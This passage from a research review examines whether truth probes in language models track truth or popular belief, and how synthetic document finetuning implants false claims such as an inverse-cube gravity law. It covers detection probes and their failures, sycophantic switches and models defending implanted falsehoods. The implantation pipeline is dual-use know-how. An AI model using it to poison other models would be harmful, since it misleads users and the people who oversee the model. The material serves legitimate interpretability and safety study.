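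In principle, such a method could find truths that nobody has labelled. But *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a probe can minimise the loss without tracking truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe could give the affirmative version 1 and the negation 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss would then be zero.

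The method tends to find whichever property stands out most in the activations. When Farquhar and colleagues randomly added one of two irrelevant words to each question, probes often sorted the questions by that word. Probes also often found a character's opinion when the text included one.

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) mentions another property that a probe might be detecting, which is how commonly people believe what a sentence says. Common belief has the same logical form as truth, since people who accept a statement generally reject its negation. A probe for popular claims would therefore have an almost perfect loss.

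### Truth or probable text?

Marks and Tegmark's strongest evidence came from testing probes on topics the probes had not been trained on. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish words as true or false. This held for probes trained with logistic regression, difference of means and contrast-consistent search.

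Training on statements together with their negations helped. A probe trained only on statements like "The city of Beijing is in China" may learn to detect that Beijing and China go together. This association indicates truth in that sentence but falsehood in "The city of Beijing is not in China", so a probe trained on both can't rely on it.

The probes might still have detected how probable the text was rather than whether it was true. For plain statements about Spanish words, truth had a correlation of 0.95 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave to the text. For negated statements, the correlation was negative, at −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for Spanish words. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though "France" makes the sentence false.

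As a control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on snippets of ordinary text that ended with either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. These probes did well at telling true statements from false ones in datasets where the true statements tended to be more probable text, but did worse than chance in some datasets where they tended to be less probable. This is good evidence that the truth probes had detected something other than how probable the text was.

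To test whether the model uses the direction, they changed its activations while it was labelling statements about Spanish words. They scaled the direction so that adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one, as the probe measured them. Let $D$ be the probability of answering TRUE minus the probability of answering FALSE. For false statements the effect is

$$\text{effect}=\frac{D_{\text{false, direction added}}-D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}}-D_{\text{false}}}$$

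An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labelled true ones. For true statements, the researchers subtracted the direction and measured the shift toward FALSE.

| Training text | Method | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
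| Cities and negations | Contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from statements about cities almost reversed the smaller model's answers about Spanish vocabulary, which is hard to explain if the probe had found only a quirk of the city sentences. But the probable-text direction (last row) also had a large effect, perhaps because probability and truth are closely related in statements about Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark couldn't fully explain this effect. The case against the probable-text explanation therefore rests more on the sorting results than on the interventions.

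None of this separates truth from popular belief. Negation makes a false sentence probable, but nobody believes that Paris is not in France, so belief and truth agree in the negated sets too. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements can't distinguish truth from features such as "commonly believed". In one of their less tidy test sets, they kept only the statements whose true-or-false labels human raters agreed on, so a probe for what the raters believed would have scored perfectly.

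### Why probes fail on negation

Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested earlier truth probes on sentences containing "not". A probe that detects truth should work on these sentences too, but probes that did well on ordinary statements failed on their negations. Contrast-consistent search had similar trouble.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that the failure depends on the layer. The paper measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

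In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on plain statements about cities was nearly perfect on other such statements from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC on the negated statements was about 0, but by the middle layers it worked on both kinds. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, compared with about 10% for a direction that doesn't reverse. The two were level at layer 12, and after that the second accounted for more. The model seems to represent whether a city and a country belong together first, and whether the sentence is true only later.

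That is reassuring about the later layers, but another of their results matters more for popular errors. The probes worked best when the model could recall a fact, and worse when the truth depended on intermediate steps, such as counting cities in a list or evaluating an expression with several operations. To work out that the Great Wall isn't visible from the Moon, a model must combine the wall's width, the Moon's distance and the limits of the eye, and a standard truth probe might not register the result. Asking the model to assess correctness changed the probes' directions and sometimes improved transfer, though mainly on factual recall.

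Negated questions are harder still, because the model also has to reverse its answer. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) fitted a difference-of-means probe while models answered "Is the proposed answer correct?". The probe's AUROC was 0.815, but it fell to 0.650 when the question became "Is the proposed answer incorrect?".

To see whether the judgement had changed or only its expression, they proceeded as follows:

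1. Give the model the same content under two instructions and subtract one set of activations from the other.
2. Repeat this over many inputs and find the few directions, typically about eight, in which the differences concentrate.
3. Remove those directions from the probe.

The corrected probe is $(I-EE^{\top})w$, where $w$ is the original probe and the columns of $E$ are the directions from step 2. It scored 0.802 on the negated question, even though Jang and colleagues had left negated correctness questions out of step 1. The correction raised AUROC from 0.504 to 0.827 on negated questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and from 0.480 to 0.891 on negated questions about safety.

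So when a probe fails, the model may still represent the judgement, mixed with instructions for how to express it. Finding the expression directions required no labels, but fitting $w$ required labels from standard benchmarks. The method recovers a judgement more reliably, but it doesn't show what the judgement depends on.

### One truth direction or several

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) argued that a probe trained on one or a few datasets may learn quirks of those datasets, and found that training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer. But if a model has a single truth direction, a clean sample from one subject should be enough to find it.

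In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models have both general and specialised truth directions. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind transferred well to the others, but all the probes did little better than chance on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

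One was sycophancy, in which the model answered a science question, then answered it again after a user claimed relevant expertise and endorsed a different option. Ying and colleagues counted a switch to the user's option as a lie. Some of these switches may have been honest, because a mathematics PhD's opinion is evidence about a mathematics question. A truth probe should not flag an honest switch as a lie.

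In the other test, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements then counted as lies because they disobeyed the instruction. Under this labelling, a probe that tracked truth should have scored near 0 and one that tracked the user's expectations near 1, but the score was 0.55.

A probe trained on every kind of data at once did well on all of them, so some general truth direction exists, but it may contribute little to the model's answers. Steering the model along specialised directions made it more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general one made its performance slightly worse. Probes trained on other kinds of truth also transferred less well to sycophantic answers after post-training, scoring 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the chat version.

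Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to sorting statements into only two groups. A model may have no information about a claim, and a two-way probe will still put it on one side or the other. They identify three mistaken assumptions in earlier work:

- Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one axis.
- Labels based on human knowledge match what the model knows.
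- The last token carries the whole signal.

Their own probe reads every token and sorts statements into true, false and neither. The "neither" statements are about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". The method can return more than one label for a statement, and it calibrates these sets of labels to include the correct one at a chosen rate. A set with two labels indicates uncertainty. Dies and colleagues' measure of belief stability also relies on a three-way probe of this kind.

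Across 16 models, standard probes didn't find a reliable direction that transferred, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model. The models didn't represent truth and falsehood as exact opposites, and "neither" had its own signal. This matters for separating truth from popularity because many unpopular truths are just obscure. If a two-way probe scores one of them as false, the model may reject the claim or may never have seen it.

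### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A truth direction would be of little use if it changed with the conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a factuality direction to Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model, using basic questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then told the model that it was opposite day. After a few reversed answers, false answers scored as more factual than true ones along that direction.

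The probe may have learned which answer was expected, so Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data, labeled according to the facts, to find a direction that would still track truth in those examples. They then replayed a conversation in which a model gradually endorses the spiritual power of chakras and declares itself a god. On questions about chakras, the new direction also reversed, and the model's accuracy fell from 78% to 0%. On general questions, the direction mostly held, and accuracy fell only from 99% to 95%. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the direction switched back and forth with each speaker. Contrast-consistent search did worse than chance on questions about the topic of a long conversation, and was sometimes unreliable even on general questions.

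Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a change of belief. The back-and-forth argument supports that interpretation, as does the finding that stories presented as science fiction had much less effect. But they tested few conversations and didn't establish that the direction causes the answers.

A probe's score can also reverse while the activations still contain information about truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends applying one fixed probe in every condition and reporting its results alongside those of new probes fitted in each condition. If a new probe still separates true from false, the information has moved but is still in the activations. The paper also recommends training probes on examples of both compliance and deception, because in ordinary conversations the true answer is usually the one the model is supposed to give.

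Role-play doesn't always have such a strong effect. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie. They measured how the models represented claims that the character would have believed but are now known to be false, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Training Llama-3.3-70B on 300 answers in character made it identify as the character 98% of the time but raised the score of these claims by only 0.05. A more thorough form of character training raised it by 0.12.

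The largest shift came from "emergent misalignment", in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely. False claims that denied or praised historical atrocities rose by 0.28. A model can evidently act out a belief without representing it as true, and the size of this gap depends on the kind of training.

### Where truth and popularity diverge

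The decisive test of whether a probe tracks truth or common belief would be to train it on uncontroversial statements and then apply it to popular falsehoods and unpopular truths. It should give the popular falsehoods low scores if it tracks truth and high scores if it tracks common belief. These falsehoods must stay out of the training data, because a probe trained on them with correct labels may learn some other feature that happens to match the labels.

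Few studies come close to this. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained probes on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and made models more truthful by shifting their activations along the directions the probes found. But those probes were trained with labels for the misconceptions and could have relied on surface clues in the benchmark's answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), a study of information that Chinese models withhold, also used TruthfulQA to test its truthfulness probes. Even if a probe succeeded on the benchmark without such labels or clues, the result could reflect corrections the model had memorized in training.

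The closest test so far is a side result from Sturgeon and colleagues. They trained a probe on Marks and Tegmark's simple statements and applied it to claims about the characters' eras. Some of the false claims were popular at the time, such as the theory that an invisible aether carries light. Other false claims covered similar topics but would have seemed false to the character.

| Statements | True by today's consensus | Accepted in the character's era | Average probe score |
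|---|---|---|---|
| Era-true | Yes | Yes | +0.41 |
| Era-false | No | No | −0.97 |
| Era-believed | No | Yes | −1.10 |

Past popularity didn't raise a falsehood's score. Once-popular falsehoods scored 0.13 lower than falsehoods the character would have rejected, and 1.51 lower than the truths. In a separate comparison, truths that people of the era rejected scored 0.24 lower than truths they accepted, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

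The model did represent what each era believed. A second probe could tell once-popular falsehoods from other falsehoods with 95.2% accuracy, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (a cosine of −0.003). The scores in the table are better evidence than this cosine that the two properties are separate, because random directions in so large a space are also nearly perpendicular. Ying and colleagues also found that ordinary cosines explained only 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 98% for a version that accounted for how the activations vary.

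These results count against the simplest worry, that a truth probe just measures how many people have ever believed a claim. But they don't separate truth from what people believe now, because Sturgeon and colleagues defined "true" by modern consensus. A model can learn from any history of physics that the aether doesn't exist, and recalling that correction would produce the same low probe score.

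Ying and colleagues found that their probes for empirical facts transferred to fiction, where "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true. This suggests that probes measure something broader than truth about the world. Frodo's journey never happened, but the relevant texts support that sentence just as they support "Water boils at 100°C at sea level". The result doesn't show that models confuse fiction with fact, since people would also call both sentences true in a quiz. But it fits Ravfogel and colleagues' account of how truth directions arise, in which "true" means whatever usually appears in the text.

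Researchers could use Sturgeon and colleagues' method to study current misconceptions. They could train one probe for truth on simple facts and another for what people today believe, then compare how the two probes score those misconceptions. Until someone does this on a large scale, there will still be little evidence that truth probes detect truth where it conflicts with popular opinion.

### Do these representations count as beliefs?

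Herrmann and Levinstein give four criteria for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use in producing the output. The truth directions that researchers have found meet these criteria to very different degrees.

Representations of truth become more logically consistent with depth. Probes on early layers fail on negation, but probes on the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B handle it. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on single statements in the same model also transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or", although they did less well with "or" on several topics. Contrast-consistent search can't add much evidence of this consistency, because it is designed to find a direction that is consistent under negation.

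The evidence that models represent truth uniformly is mixed. Probes transfer from definitions to logic and from numbers to Spanish vocabulary, which is impressive for a linear rule. They do much worse on sycophantic answers and multi-step calculations, and a fixed direction can swap true and false on one subject in the middle of a conversation while still separating them correctly on others. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's results suggest that these failures come partly from looking for a single axis. Three-way probes might give more uniform results, but that wouldn't explain the reversals.

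Models use some of these directions. Marks and Tegmark's interventions changed how LLaMA-2 labelled statements, and those of Jang and colleagues shifted models' verdicts similarly. The general direction that Ying and colleagues found didn't improve answers, so the direction that transfers most widely may not be the one the model relies on. Models' behaviour gives some independent support. When Sturgeon and colleagues challenged models that had learned to play historical characters, the models defended about 27% of the false claims whose probe scores were one standard deviation above average, and about 7% of those one standard deviation below. The correlation was 0.21, so a probe score only weakly predicts how firmly a model will hold a claim.

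The accuracy results look best but are the hardest to interpret, because a probe can score well by tracking popular opinion instead of truth. If 98% of the widely accepted statements in a test set are true and 98% of the widely rejected ones are false, a probe that perfectly followed popular opinion would score 98%. Only the remaining 2% of statements could distinguish it from a probe for truth.

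## Experiments that implant a false belief

A model can reject most popular errors by recalling a published correction. Researchers can set a harder task by training a model on thousands of documents that take a falsehood for granted, then asking it what is wrong. None of these documents mentions the error, but the falsehood still conflicts with much of what the model learned earlier.

Suppose the documents teach that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. For a planet moving at speed $v$ in a circular orbit of radius $r$, gravity must supply an acceleration of $v^2/r$. If the pull is $k/r^3$, where $k$ is a constant, then

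$$\frac{v^2}{r}=\frac{k}{r^3}\quad\Rightarrow\quad v=\frac{\sqrt{k}}{r}\quad\Rightarrow\quad T=\frac{2\pi r}{v}\propto r^2$$

where $T$ is the length of the planet's year. Under the real inverse-square law, $T\propto r^{3/2}$. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last $5.2^2\approx27$ Earth years under the false law and $5.2^{1.5}\approx11.9$ under the true one. It lasts 11.9. Any large model has read Jupiter's distance and the length of its year many times, mostly in texts that weren't trying to defend Newton.

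Models trained from scratch on consistent falsehoods generally showed no preference for the truth, but unlike large pre-trained models, they had little other knowledge that could have exposed the falsehoods.

### How synthetic document finetuning works

The usual way to implant a claim is synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on generated documents that all presuppose it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested the method in detail. Their procedure has four steps:

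1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including supporting evidence and consequences. One false claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. Its description included an invented discoverer, brain scans and an analysis of 14 million trades.
2. Have a language model list types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then plan, write and revise documents of each type. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.
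3. Put a short tag at the start of each document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
4. Train an assistant model, Llama 3.3 70B, to predict this text, as in pre-training.

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, and sorted them into four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Example | What the model already knows |
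|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that conflicts with it on inspection |
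| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science or history |

Models typically came to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and egregious claims needed more. The apparent authority of the documents hardly mattered. Replacing invented people and institutions with real ones, or removing them, made no clear difference, though replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief somewhat. The weak effect of authority is a little surprising, because models have shown some preference for reliable or formal-looking sources in other training experiments, although here no other documents in the same training run contradicted the claim.

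For comparison, the researchers tried two other ways of implanting the claims. One was to assert the claim in a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation), using the most effective of 20 prompts. The other was to directly edit the weights in which the model stores a fact.

### Using the claim elsewhere

Slocum and colleagues define "belief depth" as how much an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary pre-training. They measure it by generality (whether the model applies the claim elsewhere), robustness (whether the model maintains the claim under scrutiny) and internal representation (whether the activations resemble those for true statements).

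To test whether an implanted belief generalized, the researchers gave models problems that depended on the false claim without mentioning it. They asked one model, which had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F, to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The maintenance estimate depends on baking temperature because hotter ovens wear out sooner.

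Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers excluded ambiguous responses from the belief rate. If 30 responses out of 100 fitted the false claim, 10 fitted the truth and 60 were ambiguous, the belief rate would be 75% (30 out of 40). The rate would therefore overstate a model's belief in the false claim if its doubts showed up as vague responses.

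Models used the implanted claims widely, except for some egregious claims. The implanted inverse-cube law even affected one model's estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. The documents were all in English, but models gave matching answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. The variety of the documents mattered for this kind of transfer. Models trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions just as confidently but were less likely to use the claim elsewhere.

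The system prompt also did well on generality, while direct editing did poorly. A model can evidently reason at length from a claim just because its instructions assert it, so generality alone is weak evidence of belief.

### Asking the model to find the error

Slocum and colleagues tested how robust the beliefs implanted by each method were. They told models that they had just been trained on something false, and instructed them to reason from first principles and "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". Belief in the false claims fell only slightly in models that had trained on the documents, and much further in models that had only the system prompt.

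One implanted claim was that Kansas voters approved a constitutional amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, by 52% to 48%. They actually rejected it. After the warning, the model with the system prompt gave the real result, while the model trained on the documents repeated the false one, including the margin. When asked what was false in a text containing the claim, the trained model made a muddled point about a six-week abortion ban and again concluded that the amendment had passed.

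Models also held on to most claims through four rounds of argument with another model. This is less impressive in the Kansas debate, where the opponent mainly argued that 52% to 48% was too narrow to change the law immediately. A narrow vote can change the law immediately, so the model had no good reason to give way. In a separate test, the researchers confronted models with outside facts that did contradict the implanted claims. The models usually kept the claims and found some way to reconcile them with the facts, often by saying vaguely that the matter needed a nuanced understanding.

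Getting a model to reason more didn't consistently lower its belief in implanted claims either. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers. They asked for up to 30 steps, requested more rigorous analysis, told the model to think as if it had a whole working day, or forced it to use a fixed number of tokens. Every version also asked it to look for contradictions with other known facts. In one example, the model noted that 350°F is the common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F.

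At most 10% of the reasoning texts switched between accepting and rejecting the implanted claim partway through. Those that did usually moved towards the truth on egregious claims and away from it on more plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues stopped the reasoning at about 1,200 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model, because the model had begun to repeat itself. They suggest that training has not rewarded models for questioning their firmest beliefs. The result is therefore better evidence of how Qwen3-32B uses extra time than of what reasoning could achieve.

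Belief in the implanted claims dropped substantially when a simulated web search returned the true account, far more than when the models were instructed to think. But a search that returned the false account persuaded the original model, which had no implanted beliefs, to a similar degree on most kinds of claim. The models changed their answers in response to the text they were given, whether or not it was accurate.

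### Claims that contradict basic science

Implanted claims about basic science were brittle. The model that had learned the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. When Slocum and colleagues showed models full descriptions of the true and false worlds side by side, the models mostly chose the true one if the implanted claim was egregious.

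The model still had access to the correct law, and the form of the question influenced which version it used. A request to criticise a text also hints that the text contains a mistake, which makes the task much easier than noticing the mistake while solving a physics problem.

The model may have rejected the inverse-cube law just because it had memorized the inverse-square law, without working out what an inverse-cube law would imply about orbits. Egregious claims conflict with more of what the model has learned than other claims do, but the correct version also appears many more times in its training data. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the original model gave to the false answer was a good predictor of how well they could implant it, with an $r^2$ of nearly 0.6 on most measures. The model's own rating of the claim's plausibility was a weaker predictor.

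These reversals also make it hard to say what the model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns against assuming that synthetic document finetuning has implanted a belief, since the model may be playing a role or hold the claim only in some contexts. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against role-play. They instructed the original model to pretend that a claim was true, then put it in situations where a wrong answer would do real harm. On subtle claims and events before the cutoff, the instructed model dropped the pretence much more often than the document-trained model dropped the claim. For egregious claims, it is still more accurate to describe the document-trained model as holding the claim only in some contexts.

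### What the activations show

To examine internal representations, Slocum and colleagues first used ordinary truth probes, trained on general-knowledge questions. These probes classified most implanted claims as true and the facts those claims had replaced as false. The exceptions were again mainly egregious claims.

The probes gave much the same result for claims that appeared only in a system prompt, even though models abandoned those claims under scrutiny. An ordinary probe can therefore classify a claim as true when the model is only going along with it, which fits the finding that truth directions can reverse during a conversation.

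In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any linear difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics with nothing implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics, then tested it on the one left out. Because this adversarial probe had labelled examples of implanted falsehoods, it could learn whatever set them apart. The researchers included the implanted truths so that the probe could not simply detect which topics had synthetic documents.

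The adversarial probes caught most of the false claims, but they missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. For the most plausible claims, then, this method found no linear signal that the model could have used to identify them as false.

It is less clear what the probes detected in the others. The synthetic documents used more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do, and one probe relied partly on features related to how normal a text seems. Slocum and colleagues point out that a claim can look different in the activations without the model disbelieving it. The probes also needed labels marking which claims were false, information a model lacks when it holds an error nobody has corrected.

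### A readout of internal doubt

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* uses a version of synthetic document finetuning to teach models to believe statements inside a tag. Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, putting the relevant claim in the tag before each document, and then tested it on new claims. They did not count a response as belief if it cited the prompt.

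On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. The test claims came from the same generator as the training claims. These beliefs were less firm than those produced by finetuning separately on each claim, especially when a user repeatedly told the model it was wrong.

To look for hidden doubt, the researchers used a Jacobian lens. The lens multiplies the activations $h_l$ at layer $l$ by a matrix $J_l$ that approximates how changes at that layer affect the network's last layer. The network's output step then turns $J_lh_l$ into a ranking of words. The falsity readout is the number of words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", in English or Chinese, among the top ten. The table gives its average over the middle layers when the model has just finished reading the claim.

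| Model | Claim in the prompt | Falsity readout |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Finetuned on one claim | That claim (false) | 0.006 |
| Finetuned on one claim | Claims implanted in other models (false) | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe the tag | False | 0.013 |
| Trained to believe the tag | True | 0.010 |

The original model flags a false claim almost as soon as it reads it, without being asked whether the claim is true. After being finetuned on one falsehood, the model no longer flags that falsehood but still flags others, though less strongly. The weights presumably still contain much of the knowledge that contradicts the implanted claim. If so, the flag may depend mainly on what the model has stored about that particular claim, and little on whether the claim fits with everything else it has stored. But finetuning on thousands of varied documents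 may have changed related knowledge too.

The readout has some independent support. The original model kept a false claim through two rebuttals in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% to 55% for the models trained to believe the tag. But the readout poorly predicts which individual claims a model will defend. In the model trained only on documents, a claim's readout had almost no correlation (0.03) with how often the model defended it. After further training by reward, the correlation was −0.37, meaning the model gave up flagged claims more often. That training also penalised any mention of the prompt, so the model may have learned to hide its source.

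The trained models also lost some of their doubt about false statements outside the tag. For such statements in the system prompt, the readout fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. The researchers also asked models whether invented things, such as the Ondari River, were real. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.008, compared with 0.343 for models finetuned on a single false claim and 0.116 for the model trained to believe the tag. Confidence in real things hardly changed. Implanting one falsehood can thus weaken a model's ability to recognise others, an ability it might need to find the conflict.

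### When the documents deny the claim

A real training set contains debunkings of false claims as well as repetitions of them. Slocum and colleagues added a warning to every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. This lowered belief only in egregious claims, although the model could easily recognise the warning when asked about the documents. Training on conversations in which the system prompt told the model to pretend that the claim was true did prevent belief in claims of every grade.

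Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) studied denials more closely in *Negation Neglect*, using a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. They tested six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They surrounded each document with several sentences explaining that the story was fabricated, and after training they asked the model 50 questions about each claim.

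| Documents used for training | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.5% |
| Claim with no denial | 92.4% |
| Claim with warnings before and after | 88.6% |
| Claim with warnings and the true facts | 39.9% |
| Denial within the sentence, for two claims | 0% and 7% |

When the researchers put the documents with warnings in the prompt instead, belief was only 15.3%. The model could understand the warnings but mostly failed to learn from them. It did learn from denials within the same sentence as the claim, such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". A plausible explanation is that a warning in a separate sentence leaves the false sentence intact, so training still rewards the model for predicting it word for word. Mayne and colleagues argue that training favours solutions in which the model treats the claim as true, and that solutions in which it treats the claim as false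 are unstable under further training.

This could affect how models learn from debunkings. An article that states a myth in full and only later calls it false resembles the documents that failed. NASA's statement that the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon uses the form that worked, with the denial in the same sentence as the claim. The source of a denial may also matter. In informal experiments, LessWrong contributor gabeorosan found that a plain warning had little effect on models, but they believed the claim less when a credible expert rejected it or the document named a known fiction writer as its author.

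### How implanted claims differ from popular errors

Half of the documents in Slocum and colleagues' training concerned a single claim, and none of the others were written to contradict it. Popular errors, by contrast, are spread throughout pre-training, alongside corrections and unrelated text. One of the *Negation Neglect* researchers described an unpublished test that is closer to this mix. Half of the documents supported a claim, and half denied it, with the negation in the same sentence as the claim. For the more egregious claims, the model's belief ended up near 0%. A model that only matched frequencies would have ended up near 50%, so earlier knowledge seems to have made the model reject these claims. The researcher quoted the result from memory, and it may not hold for plausible claims.

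Retracted scientific papers are a naturally occurring example of text that somebody has marked as false. In rough early experiments, the same team found cases where a model repeated a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about the subject, but identified the paper as retracted when asked about the paper itself. They didn't consider this a clean test, because the training text may also include copies of the paper from before its retraction.

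Implanted claims are also better defended than most popular errors. Their descriptions are designed to address awkward consequences, such as whether an inverse-cube law of gravity would change the length of the Earth's year. If a model tried the same calculation for Jupiter and found a discrepancy, its training documents might already have explained it away. Some popular errors, especially conspiracy theories, have similar defences, but most people who say that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon have never considered whether it is wide enough to see from there.

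In one respect the implanted claims should be easier to reject, because the model had usually read the truth before the new training, in ordinary recipes or in news reports about Kansas. It could therefore have recovered the truth by recalling it or by noticing a conflict. The failures are more informative than the successes, because a model that rejects an implanted claim may have simply recalled the correct version, while one that keeps the claim did neither.

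A language model generated all 40,000 documents from a single description, so they were also, in effect, one source. A model that treats them as independent will tend to favour the claim over information that contradicts it.

### Do stronger models notice?

So far the evidence suggests that more capable models are no better at resisting implanted beliefs, despite their greater knowledge and reasoning ability. Slocum and colleagues implanted claims in models from three families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, and the larger models believed the claims at least as firmly as the smaller ones. The method worked best on GPT-4.1, the most capable model they tested, though they had to train it on conversations instead of documents. Mayne and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and another large model, Kimi K2.5, also neglected the warnings.

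With the method that relies on a tag in the prompt, by contrast, Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of the claims. It did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases, so it was mostly following the tag. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* suggests that belief could get harder to install in more capable models, because they can more easily notice that a claim conflicts with what they know. All the models in these studies are weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

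One informal result does look like a model noticing that a claim doesn't fit. A researcher from the *Negation Neglect* team trained Kimi K2.5 on documents about a magnitude 9 earthquake that destroyed San Francisco in 2023. When asked about major events in the city that year, the model often mentioned the earthquake in its reasoning, then dismissed it as fiction, such as the plot of the 2015 film *San Andreas*. The researcher found nothing obvious in the documents to suggest that the story was fictional. But the training may have been too weak to implant the claim firmly, and the model's earlier training data included plenty of text in which San Francisco had not been destroyed.

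## Can a model find a popular error without having read the correction?

When a model rejects an implanted falsehood, it may just be reproducing what was in its earlier training data. A stricter test needs an error that nothing in the training data corrects. A good historical example is Aristotle's claim that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones, in proportion to their weight, which European scholars repeated for centuries. In 1638 Galileo published an argument against it that needs no experiment. Suppose a large stone falls at a speed of 8 and a small one at a speed of 4, and someone ties them together. The small stone should hold the large one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than 8. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone, so it should also fall faster than 8. Anyone who knew Aristotle's rule already had almost everything needed to find this contradiction.

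A convincing demonstration that a language model can do the same has four requirements:

1. The claim is common in the model's training text, which presents it as fact.
2. No correction of the claim appears in that text.
3. The premises that refute the claim do appear there.
4. The model names the conflict unprompted, or nearly so.

Testing this requires a false claim that is common in the training data, because a model can reject a rare claim without going against the majority. The correction must be absent from the data, since otherwise the model may simply be recalling it. The model also needs the premises from which it could work out that the claim is false, because without them it could only guess.

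"Nearly so" needs some limits. If researchers ask a model trained on medieval physics how fast the tied stones will fall, the model still has to notice the problem for itself. Asking it to look for mistakes in a textbook helps it a good deal, and asking it to refute Aristotle gives the game away. A model could also pass by objecting to everything, so a fair score subtracts its false alarms:

$$\text{detection}=P(\text{objects}\mid\text{popular error})-P(\text{objects}\mid\text{popular truth})$$

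A model that objects to 30% of popular errors and 25% of equally popular truths scores 5 points, barely better than indiscriminate doubt.

### Repairing a graph of beliefs

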